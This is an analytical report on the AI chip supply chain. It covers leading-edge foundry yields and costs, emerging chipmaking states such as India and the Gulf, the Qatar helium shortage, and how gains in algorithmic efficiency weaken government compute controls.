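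The yield figures come from unnamed industry insiders and don't all agree. PhoneArena reported a yield of about 55 percent in April, falling to 40 percent after sorting and packaging, while Republic World's *TSMC’s Packed, Nvidia’s Knocking, and Samsung Foundry Smells a Comeback* had already put it above 60 percent in the first quarter. The Republic World article also reports that the industry expects profitable mass production to require a yield of roughly 70 percent.

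Samsung's largest known 2 nm order, a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, runs until 2033. Spread over eight years, it brings in about $2 billion a year, roughly what TSMC earned every five days in the second quarter of 2026. A delayed engineering run has reportedly pushed Tesla's chip back six months, to late 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*). Samsung also makes an AI accelerator for Nvidia, but on an older process.

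Samsung could get more orders. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering it because TSMC's 2 nm lines are full (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, adds Broadcom as a possible customer and thinks Samsung's recovery depends on yields at its Taylor plant.

### Working chips, customers and volume

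The reports seldom give the size of the chips behind these yields. The table assumes that every reported yield is for a phone-size die of 1.2 cm². About 530 of those fit on a wafer, compared with 63 large AI dies of 8 cm². With random defects, the yield of the large die follows from that of the small one:

large-die yield = (small-die yield)^(8 / 1.2).

| | Rapidus | Intel 18A | Samsung 2 nm | TSMC 2 nm |
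|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported yield | None | about 70% | nearly 60% | 60–70% (April 2026) |
| Working phone-size dies per wafer | None shown | 370 | 320 | 320–370 |
| Working 8 cm² dies per wafer | None shown | 6 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Outside customers | None committed to volume | One, unnamed, for 18A-P | Tesla, bitcoin-mining firms | Apple and many others |
| Wafers a month | 6,000, then 25,000 (planned) | Not published | 50,000 at Taylor (planned) | 120,000 (target for end of 2026) |

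A difference of ten percentage points in yield on a phone chip becomes a threefold difference in yield on a large AI chip. At TSMC's reported price of $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, a working AI die would cost about $5,000 at the higher yield and $14,000 at the lower. Smaller dies and disabled cores would narrow the gap, but it still helps explain why Samsung can sell its own phone chips at yields that make Nvidia hesitate.

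The comparison probably makes TSMC's rivals look better than they are. TSMC's yield figures date from April, before it reached stable volume production for Apple that summer, and Intel's figure comes from its own chief executive.

TSMC and its rivals differ more in volume than in yield. The previous section's rough assumptions put TSMC at about 550,000 leading-edge wafers a month worldwide at the end of 2028. Samsung's goal for its Taylor plant is 9 percent of that, and Rapidus's 25,000 wafers a month would be less than 5 percent.

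### Why so few firms remain

A leading-edge fab cost around $2 billion in the early 2000s and now costs more than ten times as much. Rapidus will need about ¥4 trillion ($25 billion) to reach 25,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years of full production, that comes to

$25 billion / (25,000 × 60) ≈ $17,000 a wafer,

before wages, chemicals or electricity. If the fab ran half empty, the figure would be $34,000, more than TSMC charges for a finished 2 nm wafer. Subsidies can change this sum. If the state never recovered its ¥3 trillion, the rest would come to only about $4,000 a wafer at full production. But the move to 1.4 nm would then need trillions of yen more.

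Volume also improves the process, because every wafer gives engineers another chance to find the cause of a defect. Suppose, for illustration, that defects fall by 20 percent each time a firm doubles the number of wafers it has ever made. A firm making 120,000 wafers a month gains 4.3 more doublings than one that starts at the same time and makes 6,000, so its defect rate would be

0.8^4.3 ≈ 38 percent

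of the smaller firm's. Single-wafer processing is Rapidus's answer to this problem. To keep pace with TSMC, though, its engineers would have to learn as much from one wafer as TSMC's learn from 20.

Customers are also slow to switch because they have to redesign a chip for each foundry's process and worry about losing their place at TSMC. One executive told Reuters that a company that switched to Rapidus could not go back if the move failed. A foundry with few customers makes fewer wafers, so it improves its process more slowly and charges more for each working chip, which keeps other customers away.

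The present shortage could break that cycle. Akira Minamikawa of the research firm Omdia told Reuters that many customers cannot get capacity from TSMC because their orders are small or low-priority. Samsung and Intel are more likely than Rapidus to win these customers, since both can offer 2 nm-class production before 2028. By the time Rapidus can make AI chips, TSMC will have opened several more fabs, and some of the customers may have returned to it.

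### The firms that left the leading edge

GlobalFoundries is the closest precedent for Rapidus. It began in 2009 with fabs from the American chip designer AMD and money from the government of Abu Dhabi. It licensed a 14 nm process from Samsung and took over IBM's chip plants and many of its engineers in 2015. In August 2018 it stopped developing its 7 nm process, because it didn't expect enough customers to justify the expense. GlobalFoundries had state money and IBM's expertise, as Rapidus does, and also had working fabs and paying customers.

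It was one of many. Counts vary, but roughly 25 companies made leading-edge logic chips at 130 nm in the early 2000s, and only three made the move to 7 nm and beyond with EUV. Over about seven generations, that means

(3 / 25)^(1/7) ≈ 74 percent

of firms survived each step, so about a quarter dropped out every time. At that rate, an established firm would have a 55 percent chance of surviving the two generations that Rapidus plans, 2 nm and 1.4 nm. Rapidus should have a lower chance, because it has yet to complete its first. None of the companies that left has returned to the leading edge.

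Newcomers to the foundry business have sometimes done better. Samsung entered it in 2005 and reached the leading edge with help from memory-chip profits and demand from its own phone business. SMIC reached 7 nm with state money and customers that export controls had cut off from TSMC. Both had buyers who would accept an inferior process while it improved. Intel has such a buyer in its own processor business, but Rapidus has none, and this is a bigger weakness than its lack of experience. Japan could create such buyers by paying carmakers and electronics firms to order from Rapidus. Reuters reported that it already funds chip-design projects at Fujitsu and IBM Japan.

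Rapidus is more likely to shut down or become a small specialist than to supply AI chips in bulk by the early 2030s. Samsung and Intel have a good chance of winning orders that TSMC lacks the capacity to fill. To match TSMC, they would need several years of high yields and large repeat orders, which neither has achieved at 2 nm.

### What success would change

Rapidus would strengthen Japan, which a coalition already needs for materials and equipment. Minamikawa expects a leading-edge fab in Japan to help Japanese suppliers of both. Rapidus would also give Japan some control over advanced wafers, but TSMC's second Kumamoto fab will do that anyway.

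Rapidus is based in Japan and manufactures there, so Tokyo would control it as both home and host government. The Japanese government holds a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, and it can take majority control if the company gets into financial trouble. Rapidus would still depend on ASML's machines and IBM's process, so the Netherlands could limit its growth and Washington could claim authority over its exports.

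If Samsung caught up with TSMC, buyers would depend less on Taiwan and more on South Korea, which already supplies most HBM. Taiwan could then become unnecessary for a secure supply of AI chips, reducing the number of essential states from six to five. But a crisis in Korea would stop production of both memory and most of Samsung's processors, although Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, would keep making some processors.

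Intel's success would matter most to the US government, because Intel could make and package processors in the United States and develop the next manufacturing process there too. The country would still need Dutch and German lithography, Japanese materials and Korean memory, but it could do without Taiwan if Intel made enough chips.

That would take an enormous expansion. North American customers account for three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, which corresponds to roughly 410,000 leading-edge wafers a month at the end of 2028. TSMC's Arizona fabs would supply about 60,000 of these. Building capacity for the other 350,000 would cost $440 billion to $610 billion, at $25 billion to $35 billion for every 20,000 wafers a month. A reserve for AI alone would cost far less. Capacity for another 60,000 wafers a month would cost $75 billion to $105 billion, and could match the 10 million AI chips a year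 that Arizona might make in an emergency if Intel's yields on large dies were good enough.

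## India, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia as new chipmaking states

Rapidus, Intel and Samsung are all based in countries that the AI chip supply chain already relies on. India, several Gulf states and much of Southeast Asia want to join that group, and they can offer money, engineers, energy and minerals. If one of them became essential, a coalition would need one more member to secure its chip supply. A state is essential if its withdrawal would stop or greatly slow AI chip production elsewhere.

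| State | Likely role by about 2030 | Effect of withdrawal on AI chips made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| India | Chips at 28 nm and older, assembly, chip design | Little at first, then delays to new designs |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Investment, data centres | Little while other buyers are waiting |
| Qatar | Helium, data centres | Dearer helium, but production continues |
| Singapore | Flash memory, older logic chips, some of Micron's HBM | Loss of up to about 9 percent of HBM |
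| Malaysia | Assembly and testing, some advanced packaging for Intel | Delays to servers and to any AI chips Intel packages there |
| Vietnam and the Philippines | Assembly and testing, minerals | Little |

### India's fab and assembly plants

India's largest project is a fab that Tata Electronics is building at Dholera, in Gujarat, with process technology from the Taiwanese foundry PSMC. It will cost about $10.7 billion, and the government has offered to pay half. Tata plans to process up to 50,000 wafers a month there at nodes from 28 to 110 nm. TSMC began selling chips at the most advanced of these nodes, 28 nm, in 2011.

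Tata's chairman wrote in an annual report that the group would "start our chip journey at the 28nm node". But Sachdev and Phartiyal, in *Tata Electronics to launch India's first chip fab using older technology*, reported in July 2026 that the fab would begin mostly at 90 nm, the leading edge in about 2004. Tata says it always meant to add 28 nm later. The start date has also slipped from 2027, as given in February in Business Standard's *PM Modi inaugurates Micron ATMP unit; Sanand plant starts production* (2026), to mid-2028, a minister's later estimate cited by Singh in *Not cutting-edge, but can Tata's chip fab reduce India's import bill?*.

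Even at 28 nm, Dholera could add very little AI computing. Nvidia's M40, a 28 nm processor from 2015 with a die of about 6 cm², does 7 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100. If Dholera made only chips like the M40, with 90 dies on each wafer and a yield of 55 percent, a year's output would equal

50,000 × 12 × 90 × 0.55 × 7 / 989 ≈ 210,000 H100s,

less than 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. Those chips would draw about 7 gigawatts, 50 times as much as the H100s they replaced. A modern design would do better, but nobody with access to TSMC would choose to make AI chips this way.

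India has approved 11 other projects. Zee News' *India approves 12 chip manufacturing projects with Rs 1.64 lakh crore investment* counts nine packaging plants and two fabs for compound semiconductors, materials that manufacturers use instead of silicon in products such as displays and power electronics. Three of the packaging plants had started commercial production by September 2026:

- Micron's $2.75 billion plant at Sanand, also in Gujarat, turns wafers from Micron's fabs abroad into finished DRAM and flash memory. Computer Weekly's *Micron opens $2.75bn chip assembly plant in India* reports that the first shipment went into Dell laptops. Micron expects to assemble hundreds of millions of chips there in 2027.
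- Kaynes Semicon makes power modules for electric vehicles and industry.
- CG Semi's $870 million plant can package 200 million chips a year, according to Stan (2026), in *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*.

Companies could move chip assembly elsewhere if India withdrew. According to The Indian Express' *Cabinet approves Semiconductor Mission 2.0 with Rs 1.27 lakh crore outlay*, the government approved Micron's plant in June 2023 and production began in February 2026. Micron set up this large assembly plant in less than three years in a country that had hardly any such industry, and it could probably replace the plant as quickly in another country.

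In a more ambitious approved project, 3D Glass Solutions, an American company backed by Intel, plans to build India's first plant for advanced 3D packaging, in the state of Odisha. The plant could become useful to AI chipmakers if they adopted the company's technology, but the company could also build a second plant in another country.

In July 2026 India approved a second round of subsidies, worth about $13.3 billion over six years. Much of it will go to suppliers of equipment, chemicals and gases, and to research and training. This is sensible, since a fab that imports all its materials does little to reduce India's dependence on other countries. Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical have already agreed to supply or make materials for the Dholera fab, according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026).

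### Gulf money without Gulf fabs

The Gulf states have discussed much bigger fabs than India's but have no firm plan to build one. In 2024 TSMC and Samsung talked about building plants in the UAE that could have cost more than $100 billion. The Decoder's *TSMC and Samsung consider building $100B chip factories in UAE* reported that the UAE would have paid for them and that the companies had discussed letting the United States oversee production and shipments. Under such an arrangement, the UAE would have hosted leading-edge fabs without deciding who got the chips. Evertiq's *TSMC, Samsung consider building $100 billion chip factories in UAE* reported that TSMC said at the time it had no new investment plans to disclose. None of the plants TSMC has announced since is in the Gulf.

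Saudi Arabia has given up on making chips for now. Martin (2026), in *Saudi’s $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions*, reported in April that the fund, Alat, had dropped its plans for chip production. Alat had tried several times to attract chipmakers but lost out to competing governments in Asia, Europe and the United States. Iranian attacks on the Gulf in 2026 have made it harder to attract fabs to the region.

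Oman announced a fab in 2025, but investors are nervous about the technology partner, an entrepreneur with close ties to Beijing and little record in the industry. He had dropped a similar project in the UAE after a government-commissioned background check raised concerns, according to Intelligence Online's *Chinese fab entrepreneur wooing Oman pursued in Dubai courts by ex-investor* (2026). The UAE has one signed chip project, described in Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes global defence-tech race with Lockheed chip pact* (2026), but the Lockheed Martin site will be used to design and assemble military electronics, not to make wafers.

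Abu Dhabi has more influence as an investor than as a chipmaker. Its sovereign fund Mubadala owns much of GlobalFoundries, which will make interposers for TSMC from 2028. But The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement* (2026) describes production in the United States, where American law applies. If Mubadala sold its shares, the plants would keep running.

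The Gulf states matter most as customers. In November 2026 the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, up to 200,000 of which will go to American-owned data centres, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The order is about 5 percent of the AI chips Nvidia is likely to make in 2026. If Qatar cancelled, other buyers would take the chips, at least while demand exceeds supply. Cancelling would therefore hurt Nvidia less than Washington could hurt Qatar by withholding the chips.

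### What happened when the world lost Qatar's helium

Qatar has already gone through an involuntary version of the withdrawal test. It produces about 30 percent of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and in many other steps. In early March 2026, Iranian strikes shut the Ras Laffan gas complex, the source of Qatar's helium, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped supplies in the Gulf.

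Chipmaking countries looked very exposed to a loss of Qatari helium. South Korea had bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, and Taiwan had bought nearly 88 percent of its rare gases there (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). There is no affordable substitute. The president of the Minnesota chipmaker Polar told CBS News that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium in some way (*Helium is way more important than you might think*).

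Seven months later, helium prices had tripled and suppliers were rationing customers, including Polar. But a chemist interviewed in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant. SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it. American helium exports rose 70 percent, and by July the United States had become the main supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

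The chip industry uses about a fifth of the world's helium. When a third of the supply was lost, the remaining two-thirds was still more than three times what chipmakers needed, and they could outbid most other users. As with gallium, even a large price rise matters little if the material is a tiny part of a chip's cost. Other users fared worse, such as a University of Chicago laboratory whose supplier offered it half what it had used the year before.

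Qatar therefore fails the test, even though chipmakers cannot do without helium. It might have passed if the United States had not cooperated. The United States is the largest helium producer, and most of its supply comes from a single facility in Wyoming. The crisis has made the chip industry more dependent on the United States, which a coalition already needs.

### Southeast Asia

Singapore comes closest to passing the test. It is Micron's main base for flash memory and its second-largest site for assembling HBM, after Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Micron to invest $30.5 billion in Singapore*. Micron had 18 percent of the HBM market in mid-2026. If Singapore assembled just under half of Micron's HBM, its withdrawal would cost the world at most

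0.18 × 0.5 = 9 percent

of its supply. That would hurt during a shortage, but Micron could send some of the work to Taiwan. Singapore's share could rise once Micron's new HBM packaging plant there starts contributing in 2027.

Singapore's other fabs matter less for AI chips. Micron is building a $24 billion plant there that will start producing flash memory in the second half of 2028 (Micron 2026). Data centres need a lot of flash for storage, but AI processors don't, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Kioxia also make it. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC make logic chips in Singapore at nodes well behind the leading edge.

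Malaysia is much larger in assembly and testing, with about 13 percent of the world total by a commonly cited estimate. Intel has run a plant in Penang since 1972. When Covid closed Malaysian packaging plants in 2021, carmakers abroad had to cut production, so a sudden withdrawal would hurt many industries. But TSMC packages most leading AI chips in Taiwan. Intel's advanced packaging in Penang would be the main exception if large AI chip designers came to rely on it.

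Vietnam also has a large Intel assembly and test plant, and the Philippines has assembled chips for foreign companies since the 1970s. The Philippines mines a lot of nickel, but AI chips need very little of it and Indonesia mines far more. Refining a scarce chip material would give a country more bargaining power than only mining a common metal, as China has shown with gallium.

### From assembly to the leading edge

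Taiwan and South Korea both began with foreign assembly plants in the mid-1960s. The harder steps came later, when governments and large companies paid for foreign technology. Taiwan's state research institute licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to RCA to learn it. Samsung bought into a Korean chipmaker in 1974 and licensed a memory chip design from Micron in 1983.

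| | First wafer fab | Level with the leaders | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, memory | 1974 | 1992 | 18 |
| Taiwan, logic | 1977 | about 2000 | 23 |

If India took as long as earlier entrants, 18 to 23 years, after opening its Dholera fab in 2028, it would reach the leading edge between 2046 and 2051. The earlier date is based on memory chips, but AI processors are logic chips, and Samsung did not catch up in logic until about 2015, four decades after its first fab.

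This base rate is probably too optimistic, because it counts only the two successes. Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines also had foreign assembly plants by the mid-1970s, and none of them makes leading-edge processors. Singapore founded Chartered Semiconductor in 1987, the year TSMC began. Chartered never caught up, and in 2009 Abu Dhabi bought it and merged it into GlobalFoundries. India had a state-owned fab in the 1980s, but a fire destroyed it in 1989.

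New entrants have some advantages. They can buy machines with much of the process knowledge built in, and PSMC is training Tata in a process that already works. But leading-edge technology keeps advancing, and the fabs that use it keep getting more expensive.

A country could get leading-edge production much faster by persuading TSMC or Samsung to build a fab. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. On that schedule, if TSMC agreed in 2027 to build a fab in India or the UAE, the fab would reach volume production in about 2031, though the host would share control of it with TSMC and the United States.

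### A seat without a chokepoint

Governments can want a partner for reasons that the withdrawal test leaves out. India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE are among the ten signatories of Pax Silica's latest declaration, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

An AI server contains many cheap, mature chips that manage power and signals, and the Nexperia dispute showed that a shortage of simple parts can stop a car factory. Nexperia now plans to have Tata make some of its power transistors at Dholera, in India. A second source there would make such disputes less damaging, even if the world could manage without it.

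India's best claim to coalition membership may be its engineers. By a common estimate, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, many of them for American companies. Micron alone employs more than 7,000 people in the country (Kumar, *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand*, 2026). The government wants a pool of 85,000 skilled chip engineers during the decade, and one programme has already trained 68,000 students (The Siasat Daily, *India approves 12 chip projects worth Rs 1.64 lakh crore*, 2026). If Indian designers stopped work, TSMC could keep making existing AI chips, but the next generation would be delayed. The government would struggle to use this as a threat, though, because the engineers work for foreign companies and many could move abroad.

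In return, these states want investment, technology and reliable access to AI. Reliability became more important in June 2026, when Washington abruptly restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Washington later reversed the decision, but India asked for assurances that it would not happen again. Simanjuntak (2026) suggests that Southeast Asian governments could bargain together for advance notice of such restrictions, technology transfer, and plants to process minerals before export. She thinks this is unlikely, because the Philippines and Indonesia produce most of the region's critical minerals and can get good terms on their own.

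Most of these governments also have reasons to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore trades heavily with China but lets American forces use its bases. In a 2026 survey, 66.3 percent of Singaporean respondents said they would side with China if forced to choose, up from 47.1 percent a year earlier. In the same survey, 76.8 percent of Filipino respondents chose the United States. Malaysia and Indonesia have signed trade deals with Washington without joining Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia's Alat invested in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and agreed to make surveillance equipment with a Chinese company that the United States had banned.

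India, the Gulf states and Southeast Asian countries still have little choice of AI chip supplier. Huawei can't meet demand even in China, so any government that wants hundreds of thousands of advanced processors has to satisfy Washington. The United States long blocked large sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China. If China became a large exporter of AI chips, these governments could bargain with two suppliers, and the United States would have to offer them more to keep them in its coalition.

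## Algorithmic efficiency and the need for leading-edge chips

A government that cannot buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may later need far fewer, because AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. How soon the chips already in circulation would be enough depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, which researchers have struggled to measure.

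### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They compare how many FLOP it took to reach the same performance in different years:

efficiency gain = FLOP needed before / FLOP needed now.

The measured efficiency gain depends on the performance level researchers choose as a target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the gain looks small if the target is easy, because early models could reach it with a little more computation, but can look enormous if the target is one that early models might never have reached with any realistic amount of computation.

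The best-known estimate is about 3 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and how well each predicted the next word in standard texts. They assumed that a model's error falls steadily as its number of weights N and its amount of training text D increase,

error = A / N^α + B / D^β,

and that better methods work like a yearly increase in N and D. On this basis, the computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months. The 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 5 and 1.8 times a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and newer models owe much of their ability to later stages.

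Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability C, then compared models that Meta had trained in the same way with different amounts of computation F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k measures how much more computation helps, and b rises as methods improve. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

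e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. Estimating k from one generation at a time gives 4, 5 or 20 times a year, and the error margins range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Followers may gain efficiency faster than that. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of a benchmark index, Scher fitted a line through the models that each reached it with less computation than any before it. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but the rates for single lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

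A critic objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had made catching up look easy. Scher removed them and still got 16 and 44. It is harder to answer the objections that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and that some newer models need less training because they do more computation when they answer. Scher and the critic differed less than the argument suggests, since the critic also expected roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year.

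| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in computation per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 5 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark capability | about 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times, around a best guess of 20 |

Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, now guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he adds that this guess might change from day to day. He also reports a serious objection to the 2024 estimate, that it treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. The evidence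 doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year."

### Where the gains come from

OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should have been roughly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

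One explanation is that some methods save more computation in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. These included the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and is now used in almost all language models. In very small runs, the improvements they tested together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Including other researchers' estimates for the improvements they did not test raised the factor to about 76, compared with the 22,000 that the 2024 estimate implies.

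The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run, from 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, it reached about 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

That works out to a factor of about 2.1 a year since 2012, most of it from using two ideas at ever larger scale. The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights and the 2023 runs used roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

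If Gundlach and colleagues are right, large developers gain more from new methods than small ones do. Limits on chips would then slow a rival's research as well as its training runs, because a method can look useless until someone tries it at scale. But a rival can still adopt methods that others have tested and published.

Better training data is another explanation for the efficiency gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) reports small experiments in which changes to data between 2019 and 2025 improved efficiency more than changes to model design did.

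Some of the data comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of Google's BERT with 3 percent of the computation, not counting the computation Google used to train BERT. Followers who use distillation still depend on someone else's larger training run, so they would probably catch up more slowly if the leaders withheld their best models.

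### A worked example

Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed of 989 trillion operations a second, one Nvidia H100 does in 90 days

0.4 × 989 × 10¹² × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and the job takes about 32,500 chips. If the computation needed falls by a factor g every year, then after t years the job takes

32,500 / gᵗ chips.

| Fall per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
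|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 15,500 | 3,500 | 800 |
| 3 times | 10,800 | 1,200 | 130 |
| 6 times | 5,400 | 150 | 4 |
| 16 times | 2,000 | 8 | 1, for three days |

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a single H100 would be enough after nine and a half years, or after less than six if efficiency grows sixfold every year. Counting from 2026, both dates come before 2037, the earliest year in the AI Futures Project's forecast for commercial Chinese EUV. The outsider could also replace the 130 H100s in the table with about 420 of Nvidia's A100s, which TSMC made at 7 nm.

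The calculation assumes that the capability stays fixed, that the developer knows the latest methods and has good data, and that the yearly efficiency gain holds as the training run shrinks. The last assumption is the weakest, because each year's improvement has to work on a smaller run than the year before, and the most important past methods worked best on large runs. If the yearly gain started at 6-fold and shrank by a fifth each year, the total gain after five years would be about 835-fold instead of 7,776-fold, and the training run would take 39 chips instead of 4.

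Memory may also set a minimum number of chips. Four H100s hold 320 gigabytes, while Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, and training takes several times more memory than the weights alone. Four chips would be enough only if a much smaller model could have the same ability. Ho and colleagues (2024) warned against assuming this. They never directly observed even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain, and saw no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones.

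Even the low rates matter for a coalition, because 800 chips would fill only a modest data centre. China doesn't have to wait, since 32,500 H100s amount to less than 4 percent of the computing power Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. For a capability of this size, the chokepoints already restrain only smaller states and companies.

### Wider access and higher performance

Efficiency improvements also help the leading AI developers, who have more hardware to use them on. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year.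 This benefits the biggest spenders too, so they usually reach new capabilities first and others reach them later.

Part of the access effect comes from cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 5.7 over five years. An outsider cut off from new chips would miss most of that gain and have to rely on better algorithms and data.

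The capability scale in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an idea of how far such an outsider would fall behind. With training computation held constant, better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In one year, then, an outsider with a fixed amount of hardware makes the progress that the leaders make in

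0.3 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55 years,

and falls about five and a half months further behind. After five years the gap would have grown by more than two years. The range for the effect of better methods, 0.1 to 0.5 units, puts the yearly loss anywhere between one month and ten.

A growing gap does not keep the outsider from reaching a given level of performance, and it matters less where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one offers little advantage. Some dangerous capabilities may work similarly. If a model can already guide someone through making a biological weapon, a smarter model in another country does not by itself remove the danger. Leaders could use their models for defence, such as by fixing software flaws before attackers with weaker models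 exploit them, but in biology the attacker may have the advantage.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Better efficiency alone would struggle to produce such a short lag. If a follower trains with a fraction 1/r of the leader's computation, it has to wait

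ln r / ln g years

for efficiency to make up the difference. With a tenth of the computation, that is 25 months at 3 times a year, 15 months at 6 times and 9 months at 20 times. The developers of open-weight models therefore probably use more than a tenth of the leaders' computation, learn from the leaders' models, or do better on benchmarks than in practice. All three may be true.

The short lag matters greatly for control because once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can have the capability without training anything. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a terabyte of weights. A coalition could deny a country the 32,500 chips for a training run for years, and the country could still get the trained model if a company elsewhere released the weights.

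### Why demand for chips keeps growing

More efficient training has not reduced the demand for chips, partly because developers now use so much computation for reinforcement learning and for running reasoning models. Reinforcement learning requires running a model on many problems and strengthening whatever led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning models also write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Their scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times more computation.

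Estimates of training efficiency mostly miss the trade-off between pretraining computation and running costs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, but made them much more expensive to run.

Widespread use of a model can take far more computation than training it. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write one, so the computation in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would be enough to write 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If 100 million people each had the model write 5,000 tokens a day, they would use that much computation in 1,000 days. If they used AI agents that wrote 100 times as much, they would use it in ten days.

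Better methods also make models cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate of about a threefold improvement each year, close to the usual figure for training. So far, use has grown fast enough to absorb the savings, as the shortages of wafers, memory and packaging show.

A coalition can keep considerable power over AI even when outsiders can train good models. A country with 130 chips might match a capability that once took 32,500, but it could not offer the model to its whole population or run millions of copies for its companies and army. That would take large numbers of chips, preferably with fast memory, so the country would again face the chokepoints in HBM and lithography.

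### How governments lose control

Laws based on training compute can't use a single threshold to account for both larger training runs and more efficient algorithms. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari reports advice to raise this to 10²⁶, since the largest runs keep growing and a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Better efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. In the worked example, if efficiency triples every year, a rule meant to catch one particular capability would have to drop from 10²⁶ FLOP to 4 × 10²³ within five years.

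The falling requirement is the main threat to the scheme of supervised clusters that Barnett considers. He sorts the ways of losing control by how hard they are to reverse:

| What goes wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Developers defeat the monitoring of chips | Yes |
| Governments lose track of existing chips or new production | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train across many small clusters | With difficulty |
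| Algorithms become more efficient | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible |

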